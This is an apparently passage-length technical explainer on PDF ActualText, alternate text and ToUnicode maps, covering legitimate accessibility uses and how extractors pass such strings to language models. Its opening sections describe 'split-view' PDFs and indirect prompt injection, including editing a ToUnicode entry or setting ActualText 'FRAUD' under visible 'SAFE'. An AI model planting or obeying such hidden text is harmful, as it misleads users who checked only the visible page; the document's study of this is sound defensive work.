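# ActualText and alternate text in tagged PDFs: strings that software reads in place of the visible page

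## How a PDF separates what is drawn from what is read

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is a file format for documents that must look the same on every screen and printer. Adobe introduced it in 1993, and it became an international standard, ISO 32000, in 2008. Along with the instructions that draw a page, a PDF can carry strings of text that stand in for parts of the drawing. ActualText replaces the text of a piece of content, Alt describes content that has no natural translation into text, such as a figure, and E spells out an abbreviation. Together they are called substitute strings. They do not appear on the page and exist mainly for people who use screen readers, programs that turn a document into speech or Braille.

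Many programs that extract text from PDFs for search, copying or language models read ActualText and alternate text. The format doesn't force these strings to match the visible page, so a language model can receive different text from what a person checked. The underlying cause is that a PDF stores how text looks separately from which characters it contains, and the character information may be missing or wrong.

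### Codes, glyphs and positions

The content stream is the list of instructions for drawing a page, and little of it is recognisable as text. By the time a program writes the PDF, it has already settled the fonts, letter spacing and line breaks, so the stream records which shapes to draw and where. PDF does not natively store page text as Unicode, the character numbering that most other software uses. In *Understanding UTF-8 in PDF 2.0*, Wyatt (2022), chief technology officer of the PDF Association, the format's industry body, describes the belief that it does as a very common misunderstanding. The substitute strings ActualText, Alt and E, however, can hold Unicode directly.

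Allison (2022), in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*, saved a one-page Word document containing "Hello World!" as a PDF and decompressed its content stream. The stream uses five operators to draw the capital H. BT opens a block of text, Tm sets its position and scale, Tf picks a font (named TT2 in this file), Tj paints a string, and ET closes the block. The string passed to Tj is an exclamation mark, although the page shows an H.

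This is correct, because the string holds character codes, and each code only selects a glyph, the shape a font draws for that code. In Allison's file, the code 21 (in hexadecimal, like all the codes below) selects the H in the embedded font. Most software would read 21 as an exclamation mark, but this doesn't affect what appears on screen. The other four letters follow in a second block, with small numbers between the codes that shift the letters sideways. A viewer can display "Hello" correctly without any information about which letters the glyphs represent.

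### From codes back to characters

A text extractor, meaning any software that turns a PDF into text, starts from the same codes but uses them to look up text. The font in Allison's file has a ToUnicode map, a table that gives the Unicode text for each character code. One entry maps 21 to 48, the Unicode number of the letter H, and the remaining codes map to "ello". PDFBox, the open-source library Allison used, then joined the two blocks into one string and recorded the page coordinates of every character.

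The viewer and the extractor therefore look up the same code in two different tables. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, show what happens when someone edits only one of them. In their example, the code 52 draws an R. They changed its entry in the ToUnicode map to 41, the number for the letter A, and left the font alone. The page still shows R, but an extractor that follows the map outputs A wherever the code occurs. Liu and Ming do not consider this independence a defect. The map exists to make text searchable and accessible when a font uses a non-standard encoding, and a font's outlines don't identify characters, so the map can't contradict them.

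The map can also legitimately produce more characters than the page has shapes. *Extraction of Text Content*, clause 9.10 of the 2008 standard, includes a sample map that turns the single code for a joined "ff" into two letters. One code may stand for a string of up to 512 bytes.

Many fonts have no ToUnicode map, and the clause lists fallbacks for them in order. If the font uses a standard encoding or standard glyph names, the extractor converts the code into a name and looks the name up in the Adobe Glyph List. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean fonts, it may instead use one of Adobe's published character collections. If none of these methods works, there is no way to determine the character, and the software may choose a code itself. Liu and Ming describe this last step differently, saying that the extractor treats the raw character code as a Unicode number. This is one of the choices the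 standard permits, and in Allison's file it would turn the H back into an exclamation mark. Two extractors that both follow the standard can therefore return different text from the same file.

Allison describes a 2002 conference paper by Ogura and Yamada whose PDF lacks the mappings. The paper is easy to read on screen, but copying the heading "Introduction" from Acrobat Reader produced gibberish. The program pdftotext, an extractor common in search systems, did no better. Tesseract, an optical character recognition (OCR) program that works from an image of the page, produced slightly noisy but usable text.

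Even with a complete map, an extractor has to guess at some of the text. Some programs that write PDFs store no spaces and simply start the next word further to the right, so the extractor has to infer the gap from the widths of the letters. The drawing commands can come in any order, so extractors usually sort the pieces by position, which on a two-column page can join a line in the left column to an unrelated line in the right. The content stream may also contain text that nobody can see because it is off the page, behind an image, or the same colour as the background. Some invisible text has a legitimate use. Scanning software often lays recognised text invisibly over the picture of a page so that people can select and copy it, and an extractor that discarded all invisible text would lose the words of those scans.

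### Marked content, the structure tree and tagged PDF

Later versions of the format added ways to record what the drawing instructions leave out. The smallest unit is the marked-content sequence, a stretch of the content stream marked by operators at its beginning and end. BMC begins a sequence and gives it a tag, BDC does the same and adds a list of properties, and EMC ends it. None of these operators paints anything. The PDF Association's *Document interchange*, a set of corrections to the current standard, allows sequences to be nested but requires each to lie entirely within one content stream. The property list is one place to store an ActualText string. It can also hold a number that other parts of the file use to refer to the sequence.

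The structure tree uses those numbers. It is the hierarchy of headings, paragraphs, figures and other elements that a PDF stores beside its page content, much like the nested elements of a web page. W3C's *User Agent Support Notes for PDF Techniques* describe the main difference from a web page, which is that the tree and the visible content are separate, with pointers in both directions, so the order of the elements need not match the order of drawing. The PDF Association's *Tagged PDF Best Practice Guide* (2023) gives the example of a paragraph that begins at the foot of page 4 and ends at the top of page 5. The pages hold two marked-content sequences, both linked to one paragraph element in the tree. Software that starts from a sequence on the page can find its element through an index called the parent tree.

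A tagged PDF links its content to a structure tree under the rules of the PDF standard. Adobe introduced the feature with PDF 1.4 in 2001, according to the PDF Association's *Questions and Answers about Tagged PDF*. The rules define standard element types so that different programs interpret a heading the same way, and a producer who invents new types has to map them to the standard ones. Producers must also separate real content from by-products of layout such as page numbers, which stay out of the reading order. Every font in a tagged PDF needs at least one of the standard's ways to map character codes to Unicode. Tagging takes effort, and many common tools produce no tags. Hendall (2026), in *You tagged PDFs for screen readers*, writes that most documents still lack them but gives no figure.

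A screen reader receives a PDF's text from the viewing software rather than reading it off the screen. According to Adobe's *Acrobat-PDFL SDK* documentation, Acrobat passes the text as Unicode through an accessibility interface and orders the words by walking the tag tree depth-first, finishing everything inside one element before moving to the next. The tags also let a listener jump from heading to heading, as the accessibility group WebAIM notes. If a file is untagged, Acrobat tries to infer the structure, with results that Adobe admits may be less satisfactory. The PDF Association does not consider an untagged PDF accessible at all, because the listener gets the software's interpretation instead of the author's intention.

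A blind reader therefore always depends on the extraction route. If the ToUnicode map is wrong, the structure tree is scrambled, or a substitute string is false, the reader cannot check the text against the visible page.

### What a language model receives

A language model is often in the same position. The ingestion pipeline is everything between an uploaded file and the text or images that reach the model. Liu and Ming report that applications typically begin by translating the PDF into text, which the user does not ordinarily see. This is practical because language models were first built for text input, and a system that searches a large collection for relevant passages needs text to index. Extraction also avoids the small recognition errors that Tesseract made on the 2002 paper, provided the fonts have good mappings. Libraries such as pypdf, Poppler and PDFium already parse PDFs, and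 newer products aimed at language models often wrap one of them. Hendall argues that if the file has tags and the pipeline uses them, the pipeline gets the headings and table cells that the author declared instead of guessing them from font sizes and positions.

A drawback of giving a model extracted text is that the model's information about the document depends on how the extractor works, including whether it outputs the ActualText string in place of the text decoded from the glyphs.

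Some pipelines turn each page into an image and apply OCR or a model that can interpret images. The person and the model then work from the same pixels, so a falsified map or string has no effect. However, this protection can lapse without notice. Liu and Ming found one commercial web chat in which extractor text appeared for longer PDFs but not for shorter ones.

One risk of extracting text automatically is indirect prompt injection, which means steering a language model through instructions placed in material it reads, rather than in the user's request. For example, a person might ask for a summary of a contract that contains a line addressed to the model. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reported that a litigant in Connecticut had hidden instructions to AI systems in a court filing, using 3-point white type rather than a substitute string.

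A split-view PDF is a file whose extracted text differs in meaning from its visible page. Liu and Ming define this difference by comparing two sets of claims: V(D), the claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D), the claims in the text that extractor e produces from it. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. A claim is material if it changes the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. The extraction is complete if it includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task. The definitions specify the extractor because the same file can be harmless with one extractor and split with another.

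A split-view PDF does not need to contain instructions to the model. The strings that Liu and Ming planted in their tests were all ordinary claims, with no commands. An invoice that shows one total and yields another on extraction is a split-view PDF without prompt injection. Prompt injection can also occur without a split view, as when a command to the model is printed in plain black type. A split view does not require hidden text either. In one of Liu and Ming's examples, the page shows the word "SAFE" in normal type but its ActualText is "FRAUD", so a filter that looks for concealed writing would find nothing.

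## What ActualText, Alt and E are, and where they attach

The rules for the three substitute strings are in clauses 14.9.3 to 14.9.5 of ISO 32000-2, the current PDF standard. They are based on the *PDF Reference*, the manual Adobe published before PDF became an ISO standard. The software company VeryPDF hosts a copy of the PDF 1.7 edition, whose list of places where replacement text can go reappears almost word for word in the ISO clause.

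### Replacement, description and expansion

ActualText is a replacement string for content that people read as text but that the file represents in a nonstandard way, such as a ligature (several letters joined into one glyph) or a decorated initial drawn as a picture. The *PDF Reference* defines its value as text equivalent to what a sighted reader would see. Alt is for content that has no words to replace, such as a photograph. E mainly helps programs that read abbreviations aloud. VeryPDF's copy uses the example "Dr. Healwell works at 123 Industrial Dr.", where a program can't tell from a dictionary which "Dr." means "Doctor" and which means "Drive".

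The strings also differ in whether there is a word break between consecutive ones. ActualText counts as a substitution of characters, so software should assume no word break between consecutive pieces of content that each have it. Alt counts as a substitution of a word or phrase, and consecutive Alt strings do have a word break between them, according to the clause on descriptions that VeryPDF reproduces. E follows the same rule as Alt. If a designer draws "OK" as two pictures, one for each letter, the extracted text should be "OK" when both pictures have ActualText, but "O K" when the same letters are in Alt.

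The choice between ActualText and Alt depends on what the content looks like, not on how the file encodes it. The PDF Association's best-practice guide gives the example of ASCII art, which consists of ordinary characters but needs Alt because people see a picture. A word drawn with graphics needs ActualText. *G2_F03 Graphics representing text incorrectly tagged as figure*, one of the association's deliberately faulty sample files, draws the word "paragraph" with graphics but labels it as a figure with an Alt string.

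Guidance is less consistent about what to put in E. The *PDF Reference* uses only the expansion, "Doctor". In W3C's *Providing definitions for abbreviations via an E entry for a structure element*, the string for "lb" is "pound, lb", so that a listener hears both forms and can recognise the abbreviation later. In the PDF Association's guide, the preferred approach is to put the full form in the visible text near the abbreviation, where everyone can read it.

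### Two places of attachment

A PDF can attach any of the three strings to an element of the structure tree or to a marked-content sequence in the content stream. The sequence normally has the tag Span. The structure tree also has an element type called Span, but a Span sequence does not need a matching Span element.

The following lines draw the word "office" in a font where the code 1C selects a joined "ffi". The text after each percent sign is a comment.

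```
(o) Tj                              % draw "o"
/Span << /ActualText (ffi) >> BDC   % begin a sequence, attach the string
<1C> Tj                             % draw one glyph, the joined "ffi"
EMC                                 % end the sequence
(ce) Tj                             % draw "ce"
```

A viewer paints the glyph and ignores the string. An extractor that uses ActualText outputs "ffi" in place of whatever the code 1C maps to, so the word comes out as "office" even if the font has no usable ToUnicode map.

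A photograph normally has its description on a structure element. This takes two pieces of the file, one on the page and one in the structure tree:

```
/Figure << /MCID 4 >> BDC     % begin sequence number 4 on the page
/Im1 Do                       % paint the photograph
EMC                           % end the sequence

12 0 obj                      % a separate object, outside the page
<< /Type /StructElem          % an element of the structure tree
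   /S /Figure                 % its type
   /P 11 0 R                  % its parent element
   /Pg 3 0 R                  % the page that shows it
   /K 4                       % its content: sequence number 4
   /Alt (Two herons standing in a flooded field)
>>
endobj
```

The number 4 connects the photograph to its description. Alt can also go on a Span sequence, and the *PDF Reference* gives the example of a single star-shaped character described as "six-point star". According to the PDF Association's guide, this has few if any good uses.

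The sentence about Dr. Healwell needs two expansions, each on its own sequence:

```
/Span << /E (Doctor) >> BDC                % first expansion
(Dr.) Tj                                   % draw "Dr."
EMC
( Healwell works at 123 Industrial ) Tj    % ordinary text
/Span << /E (Drive) >> BDC                 % second expansion
(Dr.) Tj                                   % draw "Dr." again
EMC
```

On a structure element, E would be an entry beside the element's type, as Alt is in the photograph's element. W3C notes that any type of element can have an E entry, and gives an example that puts "December, Dec" on the header cell of a table column.

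ActualText can sit among a page's drawing instructions as well as in the structure tree, though some papers wrongly describe it as existing only in the tree. In the "office" example the string is in the drawing instructions, so an extractor finds it while decoding the text, even if the file has no structure tree. In *Tagged PDF with ActualText* (2017), a user on Adobe's support forum described attaching ActualText to Span sequences in some Arabic text. Text copied from the version without a structure tree was right except for one extra space, while text copied from the tagged version had duplicated characters. The post is a single unanswered question, but it describes ActualText taking effect without a tree, as the standard allows. Deleting a file's structure tree therefore does not remove the substitute strings in its drawing instructions.

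The PDF Association's corrections to ISO 32000-2 now also allow ActualText on sequences tagged Artifact, which marks by-products of layout, in addition to structure elements and Span sequences. They also remove a mistyped space from the key in the clause's only example, which read "/Actual Text". The older *PDF Reference* has the same error. A space ends a name in PDF syntax, so a programmer who copied the example exactly would not have produced an ActualText entry.

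Annotations such as links and comments can have a description in an entry called Contents, and form fields can have an alternate name in an entry called TU. A search for only ActualText, Alt and E will therefore miss some of the text that a PDF provides for screen readers.

### Scope and nesting

A string on a structure element applies to the element and everything below it in the tree. If a section element has an ActualText string, that one string stands for all the paragraphs in the section. Docs.rs' *pdf_oxide 0.3.64*, the documentation of an extraction library, describes the string as overriding all descendant content. However, in the table of element entries that VeryPDF reproduces, the *PDF Reference* recommends but does not require that replacement text "apply to as small a piece of content as possible".

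Broad use also causes a practical problem, because the replacement is plain text and can't contain headings or table cells. The PDF Association's guide warns that if a table cell has ActualText, widely used reading programs present the string as loose text and the listener loses the table structure. Attaching the string to a Span element inside the cell avoids this. The PDF Association's *G2_06 ActualText provides correct extractable characters in place of OCR errors* recommends Span in every case. It accepts that ActualText may also work on some other elements, including paragraphs, captions and quotations, and rules out the rest. The format itself is more permissive than these tagging recommendations. Duff Johnson (2022) pointed out on an accessibility mailing list, in *Screen reader reading words as run-on*, that any graphics object on a page may have ActualText, however the file tags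 it.

The PDF Association's guide allows ActualText on an empty structure element as a last resort, to supply a space that the page description lacks. The guide describes this as appropriate only for white space. But the syntax is the same for a sentence as for a space, so an empty element could hold a sentence that corresponds to no mark on the page.

Marked-content sequences can nest, and strings are often inside other tagged content. In one of the guide's examples, a paragraph begins with a picture of the letter T followed by the text "he PDF format". The whole paragraph is one sequence, linked to a paragraph element. Inside it, a Span sequence with the ActualText "T" encloses the picture. The Span sequence has no number of its own, so nothing in the structure tree points to it, and a program that inspects only the tree would miss the string.

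Nested descriptions are also normal. A map can have one Alt string for the whole map and another for each country, and the guide recommends both levels where the parts are themselves illustrations.

The correct text is harder to determine when a paragraph element has one ActualText string and a word inside it has a different one on a Span sequence. The definition suggests that the element's string takes precedence, since it replaces the element and everything below it. But the clause on replacement text in the *PDF Reference* has no rule for this case, and the published corrections to ISO 32000-2 don't add one. The PDF Association's guide recommends putting the string on the structure element when it covers the element's complete content. This helps authors avoid duplicates but doesn't cover how extractors should handle them. Extractors resolve the conflict in different ways.

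An element can also have both Alt and ActualText. According to the guide, software must then make both available to the user. This requirement suits screen readers, which can offer the two separately, better than text extractors that produce a single stream of text.

Neither the clause nor the corrections cover an empty ActualText string. Taken literally, an empty string replaces the content with nothing, so the content stays visible on the page but is missing from the extracted text. A developer could just as reasonably treat an empty string as a missing entry and output the text decoded from the glyphs.

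### What PDF/UA and Well-Tagged PDF require

The base format makes all three strings optional and only recommends that an illustration have Alt, ActualText or both. PDF/UA (ISO 14289), the standard for accessible PDF, has stricter rules. Its first part, PDF/UA-1, applies to PDF 1.7, and PDF/UA-2, from 2024, applies to PDF 2.0. The PDF Association's *Well-Tagged PDF (WTPDF)* (2024) is a specification for PDF 2.0 with two conformance levels, one for reusing content and one for accessibility. A file that meets the accessibility level also meets PDF/UA-2.

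WTPDF's rules on Alt and ActualText are as follows.

| Content | String | Reuse level | Accessibility level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure element | Alt or ActualText | Recommended | Required |
| Chemical or other non-mathematical formula | Alt or ActualText | Recommended | Required |
| Characters mapped to Unicode's private-use numbers | Alt or ActualText | Recommended | Required |
| Text drawn as lines or pictures | ActualText | Required | Required |
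| Text whose intended characters differ from those the normal decoding produces | ActualText | Required | Required |
| Ruby text that leaves out characters | ActualText | Required | Required |

Unicode's private-use numbers have no published meaning, so software can't tell what characters they represent. Ruby text is the small pronunciation guide that Japanese typesetters print beside a word. It usually leaves out characters that the word already shows, so the ActualText string has to restore the full reading. Mathematical formulas need MathML, a markup language for mathematics, because a listener can't move through the parts of an expression in a plain string. PDF/UA-1 does not require E for abbreviations.

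The two parts of PDF/UA treat pictures of text differently. PDF/UA-1 requires a Figure element around any image that isn't decorative or the background of a link, even if the image only shows a word. *Tagging Images in PDF/UA-1 and PDF/UA-2* (Rayius, 2025) gives the example of a scan in which text recognition failed on the word "jumps" and left it as an image. Under PDF/UA-1, the image is a Figure with the ActualText "jumps", and some screen readers announce "The quick brown fox image jumps over the lazy dog." Under PDF/UA-2, the same ActualText goes on a Span element, and the listener hears the sentence without the word "image".

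According to *Actual Text attribute* (Kirkpatrick, 2011), a message to an accessibility mailing list, a figure with only ActualText doesn't reach the screen reader as a figure, while one with Alt, or with both strings, does. The PDF Association's *Use of ActualText on Figure structure elements* (2026) takes a similar view. It advises authors to place the Figure inside a suitable element, such as a heading, and mark it as inline. The viewer should then pass the ActualText on as plain text, so that a person using a screen reader can't tell it from real text. If the viewer announces an image, that counts as a defect in the viewer.

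### Whether the string has to match the page

These definitions are all written for truthful strings. The *PDF Reference* describes ActualText as an exact replacement, and WTPDF describes the ActualText on a figure as text that represents the enclosed content. Liu and Ming's "SAFE" page with the ActualText "FRAUD" arguably breaks these rules, because the string doesn't represent anything on the page.

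The argument is weak in practice because neither document makes the assumption a separate, checkable requirement. WTPDF deals mainly with syntax, deliberately avoids requirements about content, and warns that conformance alone doesn't make a document's content accessible. It also notes that PDF 2.0 changed the definition of ActualText on a structure element, but doesn't describe the change.

WTPDF also requires only that a figure have Alt or ActualText, not that the string be non-empty. By contrast, it explicitly requires non-empty values for a document's default language and for the names of certain layer settings.

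Authors can add a declaration to the file, for example that all images have been checked for appropriate descriptions. Readers have to take this declaration on trust.

To check ActualText, a validator would have to compare it with the visible page, not with the text decoded from the glyphs. WTPDF requires ActualText where the decoded characters are not the intended ones, so a correct string will often differ from them.

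Existing conformance checks mostly don't go that far. For PDF/UA-1, the PDF Association publishes the Matterhorn Protocol, a list of all the ways a file can fail the standard. According to *Climbing the Matterhorn* (2014), the original list had 136 failure conditions. Software alone could test 89 of them, and the other 47 needed some human judgement. The PDF Association's *The Matterhorn Protocol 1.1* (2021) added one more. PowerMapper's *PDF/UA-1* lists the conditions for figures with the type of testing each one needs. Software can detect a figure that has neither Alt nor ActualText. A person has to judge whether a figure has ActualText where Alt would suit it better, or lacks ActualText although people would read it as text. These conditions cover whether a figure has a string and whether it is the right kind, so a false ActualText on a picture of a word would satisfy them.

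Validators for PDF/UA-2 apply the same kind of test. In results that Equalify published, the software reports four failed checks under the clause on figures, which requires a figure to have one of the two strings. Any figure with either string meets that requirement.

The PDF Association's technique for scanned pages, one of a collection of worked examples, uses ActualText to correct recognition errors in the invisible text. One step is to check that the extractable characters match their visual appearance, which is the closest thing to a test that the text agrees with the page. A person can do this by reading the page beside the extracted text. Software would have to recognise the text in an image of the page and compare it with the extracted text.

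The format therefore does not prevent a mismatch between the string and the visible page. Ghostscript's *Erroneous StructureTree interpretation* (2024), a bug report about the extraction library MuPDF, describes a page that every viewer displayed as "Your document is P1% aligned with OSHA standards." MuPDF extracted "82.35%" instead of "P1%". The developers found "82.35%" in an ActualText string in the structure tree, and when the tree was removed, the extracted sentence matched the page.

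## Why the strings often differ from the page for good reasons

A substitute string that differs from the rest of the file is often correct. A pipeline that dropped all such strings would lose letters from some words, garble some Hindi text and leave figures without descriptions.

### Letters that a font's map can't express

As Kirkpatrick notes on a W3C mailing list, the ToUnicode map can turn one glyph into several letters, so ordinary ligatures don't need ActualText. But each entry in the map starts from one character code and applies wherever that code occurs, so the map can't describe two glyphs that together stand for three letters, or a glyph that stands for different characters in different places.

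*Text copied from a PDF exported using Linux Libertine G Graphite font* (Hosny, 2019) explains how the office suite LibreOffice handles the first problem. The font draws the word "The" as two glyphs, a joined "Th" and an "e". HarfBuzz, the library that selects the glyphs, also records which characters each glyph came from. For this font it assigns both glyphs to the start of the word, so LibreOffice can't determine how to divide the three letters between the glyphs. LibreOffice therefore puts both glyphs in one marked-content sequence with the ActualText "The".

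For software that ignores ActualText, LibreOffice also maps the first glyph to all three letters and leaves the "e" unmapped. Software that relies on this mapping outputs "The" plus a stray character. Hosny blames the font, which should have linked the "e" to the third letter, but an exporter has to work with the fonts people use.

The second problem is that the same glyph can represent different characters. A test file for Hosny (2018), *tdf#66597 Fix PDF text extraction for complex text*, the change that introduced this system, shows an example. The file contains a space, a no-break space (which keeps two words on the same line) and another space. The Amiri font draws all three with the same glyph. The ToUnicode map can assign that glyph only one character, the ordinary space, so the no-break space gets its own ActualText string. Without it, an extractor outputs three ordinary spaces. The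 loss is small here, but the same limit applies to letters.

Another of Hosny's tests uses Arabic text in the Reem Kufi font, which builds some letters from more than one glyph, apparently a body with separate dots or marks. The test checks that four such letters each have an ActualText string containing the letter that a reader sees. Hosny also kept entries for these letters in the ToUnicode map for older tools. An extractor that ignores the strings can therefore still recover the letters, but it may add stray characters for the leftover glyphs.

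ActualText can also preserve a character from the original text when no available font contains it and the page has to show something else. PDFium's *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, a change to the PDF library in Chrome, mentions this use.

### Hindi and the size of the string

Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, joins consonants into combined shapes and places some vowel signs before the consonant they follow in speech. The order of the glyphs can therefore differ from the order of the characters.

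Kew (2016), in *New feature REQUEST for xetex*, compared two PDFs of the same Hindi passage made with XeTeX, a typesetting program. In the ordinary version, copying and searching worked for a few characters and produced junk for others. In the second version, an experimental feature attached an ActualText string to every word, and copying and searching both worked "pretty well" in Acrobat Reader. The strings increased the file size by about 8 percent, from 22,875 to 24,662 bytes. Kew expected a larger increase in long documents, because embedded fonts made up much of this short file.

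Later that year, Wagner (2016), in *is \XeTeXgenerateactualtext included in texlive 2016?*, reported that the text was correct when pasted, exported from the viewer Okular or extracted with pdftotext, but that Acrobat Reader's "save as text" command still produced garbage.

With Kew's word-length strings, Acrobat Reader no longer highlighted selected text properly. A viewer can't match individual glyphs to characters inside a longer string, so Hosny limited LibreOffice's strings to one cluster, the smallest group of glyphs and characters that the software can match to each other. But a participant in LibreOffice's *add an option to PDF export dialog to do ActualText per word* found that Devanagari words still came out malformed when copied from Acrobat Reader, and argued for strings that cover whole words.

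Accurate strings can also make text extraction worse. In a LibreOffice bug report about Hebrew, the extraction problem began with a 2022 change that fixed unwanted gaps before vowel marks. After the change, LibreOffice wrote ActualText where it previously had not. A developer, who called text extraction from PDF "a lost cause", wrote that this confused PDF readers.

### Hyphens, initials and table rows

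Hyphenation can change the spelling of a word. The *Replacement Text* clause of Adobe's *PDF Reference* gives the German word "Drucker" as an example. Under the older spelling rules, a line break turned it into "Druk-" and "ker". The file attaches the ActualText "c" to the characters "k-", so software extracts "Drucker". Without that string, software extracts "Druk-ker", and a search for "Drucker" fails. Reutenauer, on a typesetting mailing list, notes that a ToUnicode map can't do this. The map would have to turn every "k" in that font into a "c".

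English has a similar problem with hyphens at the end of a line. A hyphen added to split "accessibility" across two lines looks identical to the one that belongs in "well-known". Reutenauer's solution is to give the added hyphen an ActualText string containing a soft hyphen, the Unicode character for a possible word break, so that an extractor can rejoin "accessibility" and leave "well-known" alone. An Apache bug report recommends putting the soft hyphen directly in the page's text, with ActualText as a fallback for fonts that have no glyph for it.

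The tagging code for LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and science, used to replace line-break hyphens with soft hyphens by default. Since January 2026, it has marked the line-break hyphens as artifacts instead (LaTeX Project, 2026). Fischer (2026) explains in *The tagpdf package*, the manual for this code, that the soft hyphen is invisible in some newer fonts, so hyphens could disappear from the printed page. The new method needs no substitute string, but it only helps software that recognises and skips artifacts.

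Decorated initials are a simpler case. In the earlier example, the T is drawn as a picture, so an extractor that ignores the string outputs "he PDF format".

The string may also contain only layout characters. In *PDF Text Extraction*, a thread on the mailing list for the cairo graphics library, a developer describes files that use ActualText to add a line ending to each row of a table. Nothing on the page corresponds to these characters, but without them the rows run together when someone pastes the table elsewhere.

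### Formulas

The meaning of a formula depends on its layout, which an extractor loses if it outputs only the characters. On a sample page from the LaTeX Project, a screen reader working without tags omitted a superscript and read the entries of a matrix in the wrong order.

Fischer lists several ways to supply the missing information. An author can attach Alt or ActualText to the whole formula or to parts of it. PDF 2.0 also lets the author describe the formula in MathML, either in the structure tree or in an attached file.

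The simplest string is the formula's LaTeX source, such as `\frac{a}{b}` for a fraction with a above b. Without it, an extractor might output only "a b". A language model can probably interpret the source, but LaTeX is less suitable for listening. The University of Utah's *Accessible LaTeX Generated PDFs* warns that the speech may sound less natural and that author-defined commands may appear verbatim.

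Other strings spell out the words to be spoken. Fischer shows a file in which every symbol has both ActualText and Alt. The digit 4 has the ActualText "4" and the Alt string ": open bracket: four", and the digit 3 has the Alt string "third s". A third symbol's ActualText is the invisible character that Unicode provides for implied multiplication, and its Alt string is "times". The page therefore shows no multiplication sign there, but a listener needs the word. Fischer doubts that this is the best way to handle mathematics, because the document has to specify the speech symbol by symbol.

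Carlisle, Doubrov and colleagues (2026) say in *Accessible Mathematical Content in PDF* that images of equations with Alt descriptions gave readers a poor experience. MathML lets software produce speech or Braille from the formula's structure. According to the PDF Association's *Best Practice Guide*, PDF/UA-2 requires it. Support used to be rare, but the PDF Association reports that the 2025 release of the screen reader NVDA can read MathML formulas with an add-on such as MathCAT. The screen reader JAWS can do so in Firefox.

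Even with MathML, the visible page doesn't always show how an expression should be read aloud. A poster from the LaTeX Project (2025) notes that |x| can mean "absolute value of x" or "norm of x". LaTeX can record which meaning the author intended, but a checker that uses only the visible page can't tell whether the recorded meaning is right.

Some honest strings exist mainly to satisfy a checker. Levin (2025), in *LaTeX/PDF accessibility updates?*, relays a report that Ally, a checker in the teaching platform Blackboard, treats formulas as images and fails a file whose formulas have no Alt. But adding Alt can now get in the way, because NVDA reads that string instead of the formula. An older checker required alternate text for every link in the tagpdf manual, so Fischer entered simple words such as "link" and "ref", which tell the reader almost nothing.

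### Scans and figures

A scanned page without recognised text gives a screen reader nothing to read. W3C's *Performing OCR on a scanned PDF document to provide actual text* calls such a document inherently inaccessible. OCR adds a text layer but makes mistakes. Adobe's *Fix text issues in scanned PDFs* says that when Acrobat recognises a word with low confidence, it keeps the original image visible and puts the recognised text behind it.

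The PDF Association's technique PDF106 corrects these mistakes. It keeps the scanned image on the page as an artifact, which screen readers ignore. The invisible recognised text is tagged, and a Span element with ActualText supplies the correct reading.

Suppose the scan shows "modern" but the OCR program read it as "modem". The file then contains an image of "modern", the hidden text "modem" and the ActualText "modern". An extractor that uses ActualText outputs "modern", and one that ignores it outputs "modem".

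A figure's alternate text normally differs from the words on the page because it describes an image. The string "Two herons standing in a flooded field" describes a photograph and needn't match any visible text. If an extractor drops the string, the extracted text will contain nothing from the photograph. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026), a guide for people who build document pipelines, points out that software can read these descriptions without rendering the images.

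The guide also reports that one client's workflow became about 50 percent faster and used about 70 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. These savings came from using the document's outline and tags to find the relevant passages, so they don't measure how much the figure descriptions contributed.

### Programs that write ActualText

Much ActualText comes from software rather than an author. Skia, the graphics library that Chrome uses to write PDFs, handles each cluster separately. If the cluster is one glyph that the font already links to the right character, Skia relies on the ToUnicode map. If the glyph has no character of its own, Skia can add a new entry to the map, as long as the text is under 256 bytes and the glyph hasn't already stood for something else. Skia puts every other cluster in a Span sequence with ActualText. In Skia's *SkPDF*, the change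 that added this feature, the developers said they wanted to make text extraction correct. They reported perfect results for left-to-right text but wanted more testing for right-to-left scripts.

Version 1.10.2 of the cairo library, an older release, takes a similar approach. It relies on the calling program to supply the original text along with the glyphs, as Mozilla's *Use cairo_show_text_glyphs()* explains. On the cairo mailing list, a developer rejected a proposal to avoid ActualText because it would have made the font-preparation code too complicated.

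cairo can also write an empty ActualText string. This happens when a cluster contains glyphs but no characters, and here the empty string means that the glyphs stand for no text. An extractor that treats an empty string as a missing entry may therefore output characters that were never in the original.

Other programs attach longer strings or leave the decision to the author. WebSupergoo's PDF library ABCpdf writes ActualText for text elements by default because extracting text from the content stream is much harder. WebSupergoo warns that some releases of Acrobat then have trouble selecting the text, and provides a setting to turn the strings off.

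| Program | When it writes ActualText | What one string covers |
|---|---|---|
| Skia | Automatically, when the ToUnicode map is not enough | One cluster |
| cairo 1.10.2 | The same, if ActualText is enabled and the program supplies the text | One cluster |
| LibreOffice | Automatically, when the ToUnicode map is not enough | One cluster |
| XeTeX | When the author turns the feature on | One word |
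| LaTeX tagging code | When an author or package requests it | Whatever they mark |
| ABCpdf | By default | One text element |

Skia, cairo and LibreOffice write ActualText among the page's drawing instructions, where it doesn't need a structure tree. A count of tagged PDFs would therefore underestimate how many files contain ActualText. A PDF saved from a browser or a word processor can contain it even if nobody was thinking about accessibility, so a filter that rejected every file with ActualText would reject ordinary documents.

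### Laws and tools that increase tagging

Carlisle and colleagues note that legal requirements for accessible content are expanding worldwide. In the European Union, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to services that include e-books, consumer banking and online shopping. In the United States, a 2024 Justice Department rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers the web content of state and local governments, including public universities. Lehmann's guide *Accessible LaTeX Reference*, written before the rule's first deadline, gave that deadline as April 2026.

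Software has also made tagging easier. A January 2026 update to *An introduction to tagged PDF files* (2020), from the online LaTeX editor Overleaf, announced that Overleaf users could now produce tagged PDFs automatically. The PDF Association expects institutions will soon be able to recompile most of their existing LaTeX documents into accessible PDFs without manual work.

In *Accessible PDFs with LaTeX*, Lehmann (2026) tells authors that a few lines at the top of a file turn tagging on, but that they must still write a description for each image themselves or mark it as decoration.

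## How extractors put ActualText in place of the page's text

ActualText affects extracted text only if the extractor outputs its string instead of the text decoded from the glyphs. The extractor has to hold back the decoded text and insert the string at the right point on the page. Poppler, the open-source library that includes pdftotext, is a useful example because its developers have published each code change separately.

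### Poppler's substitution, step by step

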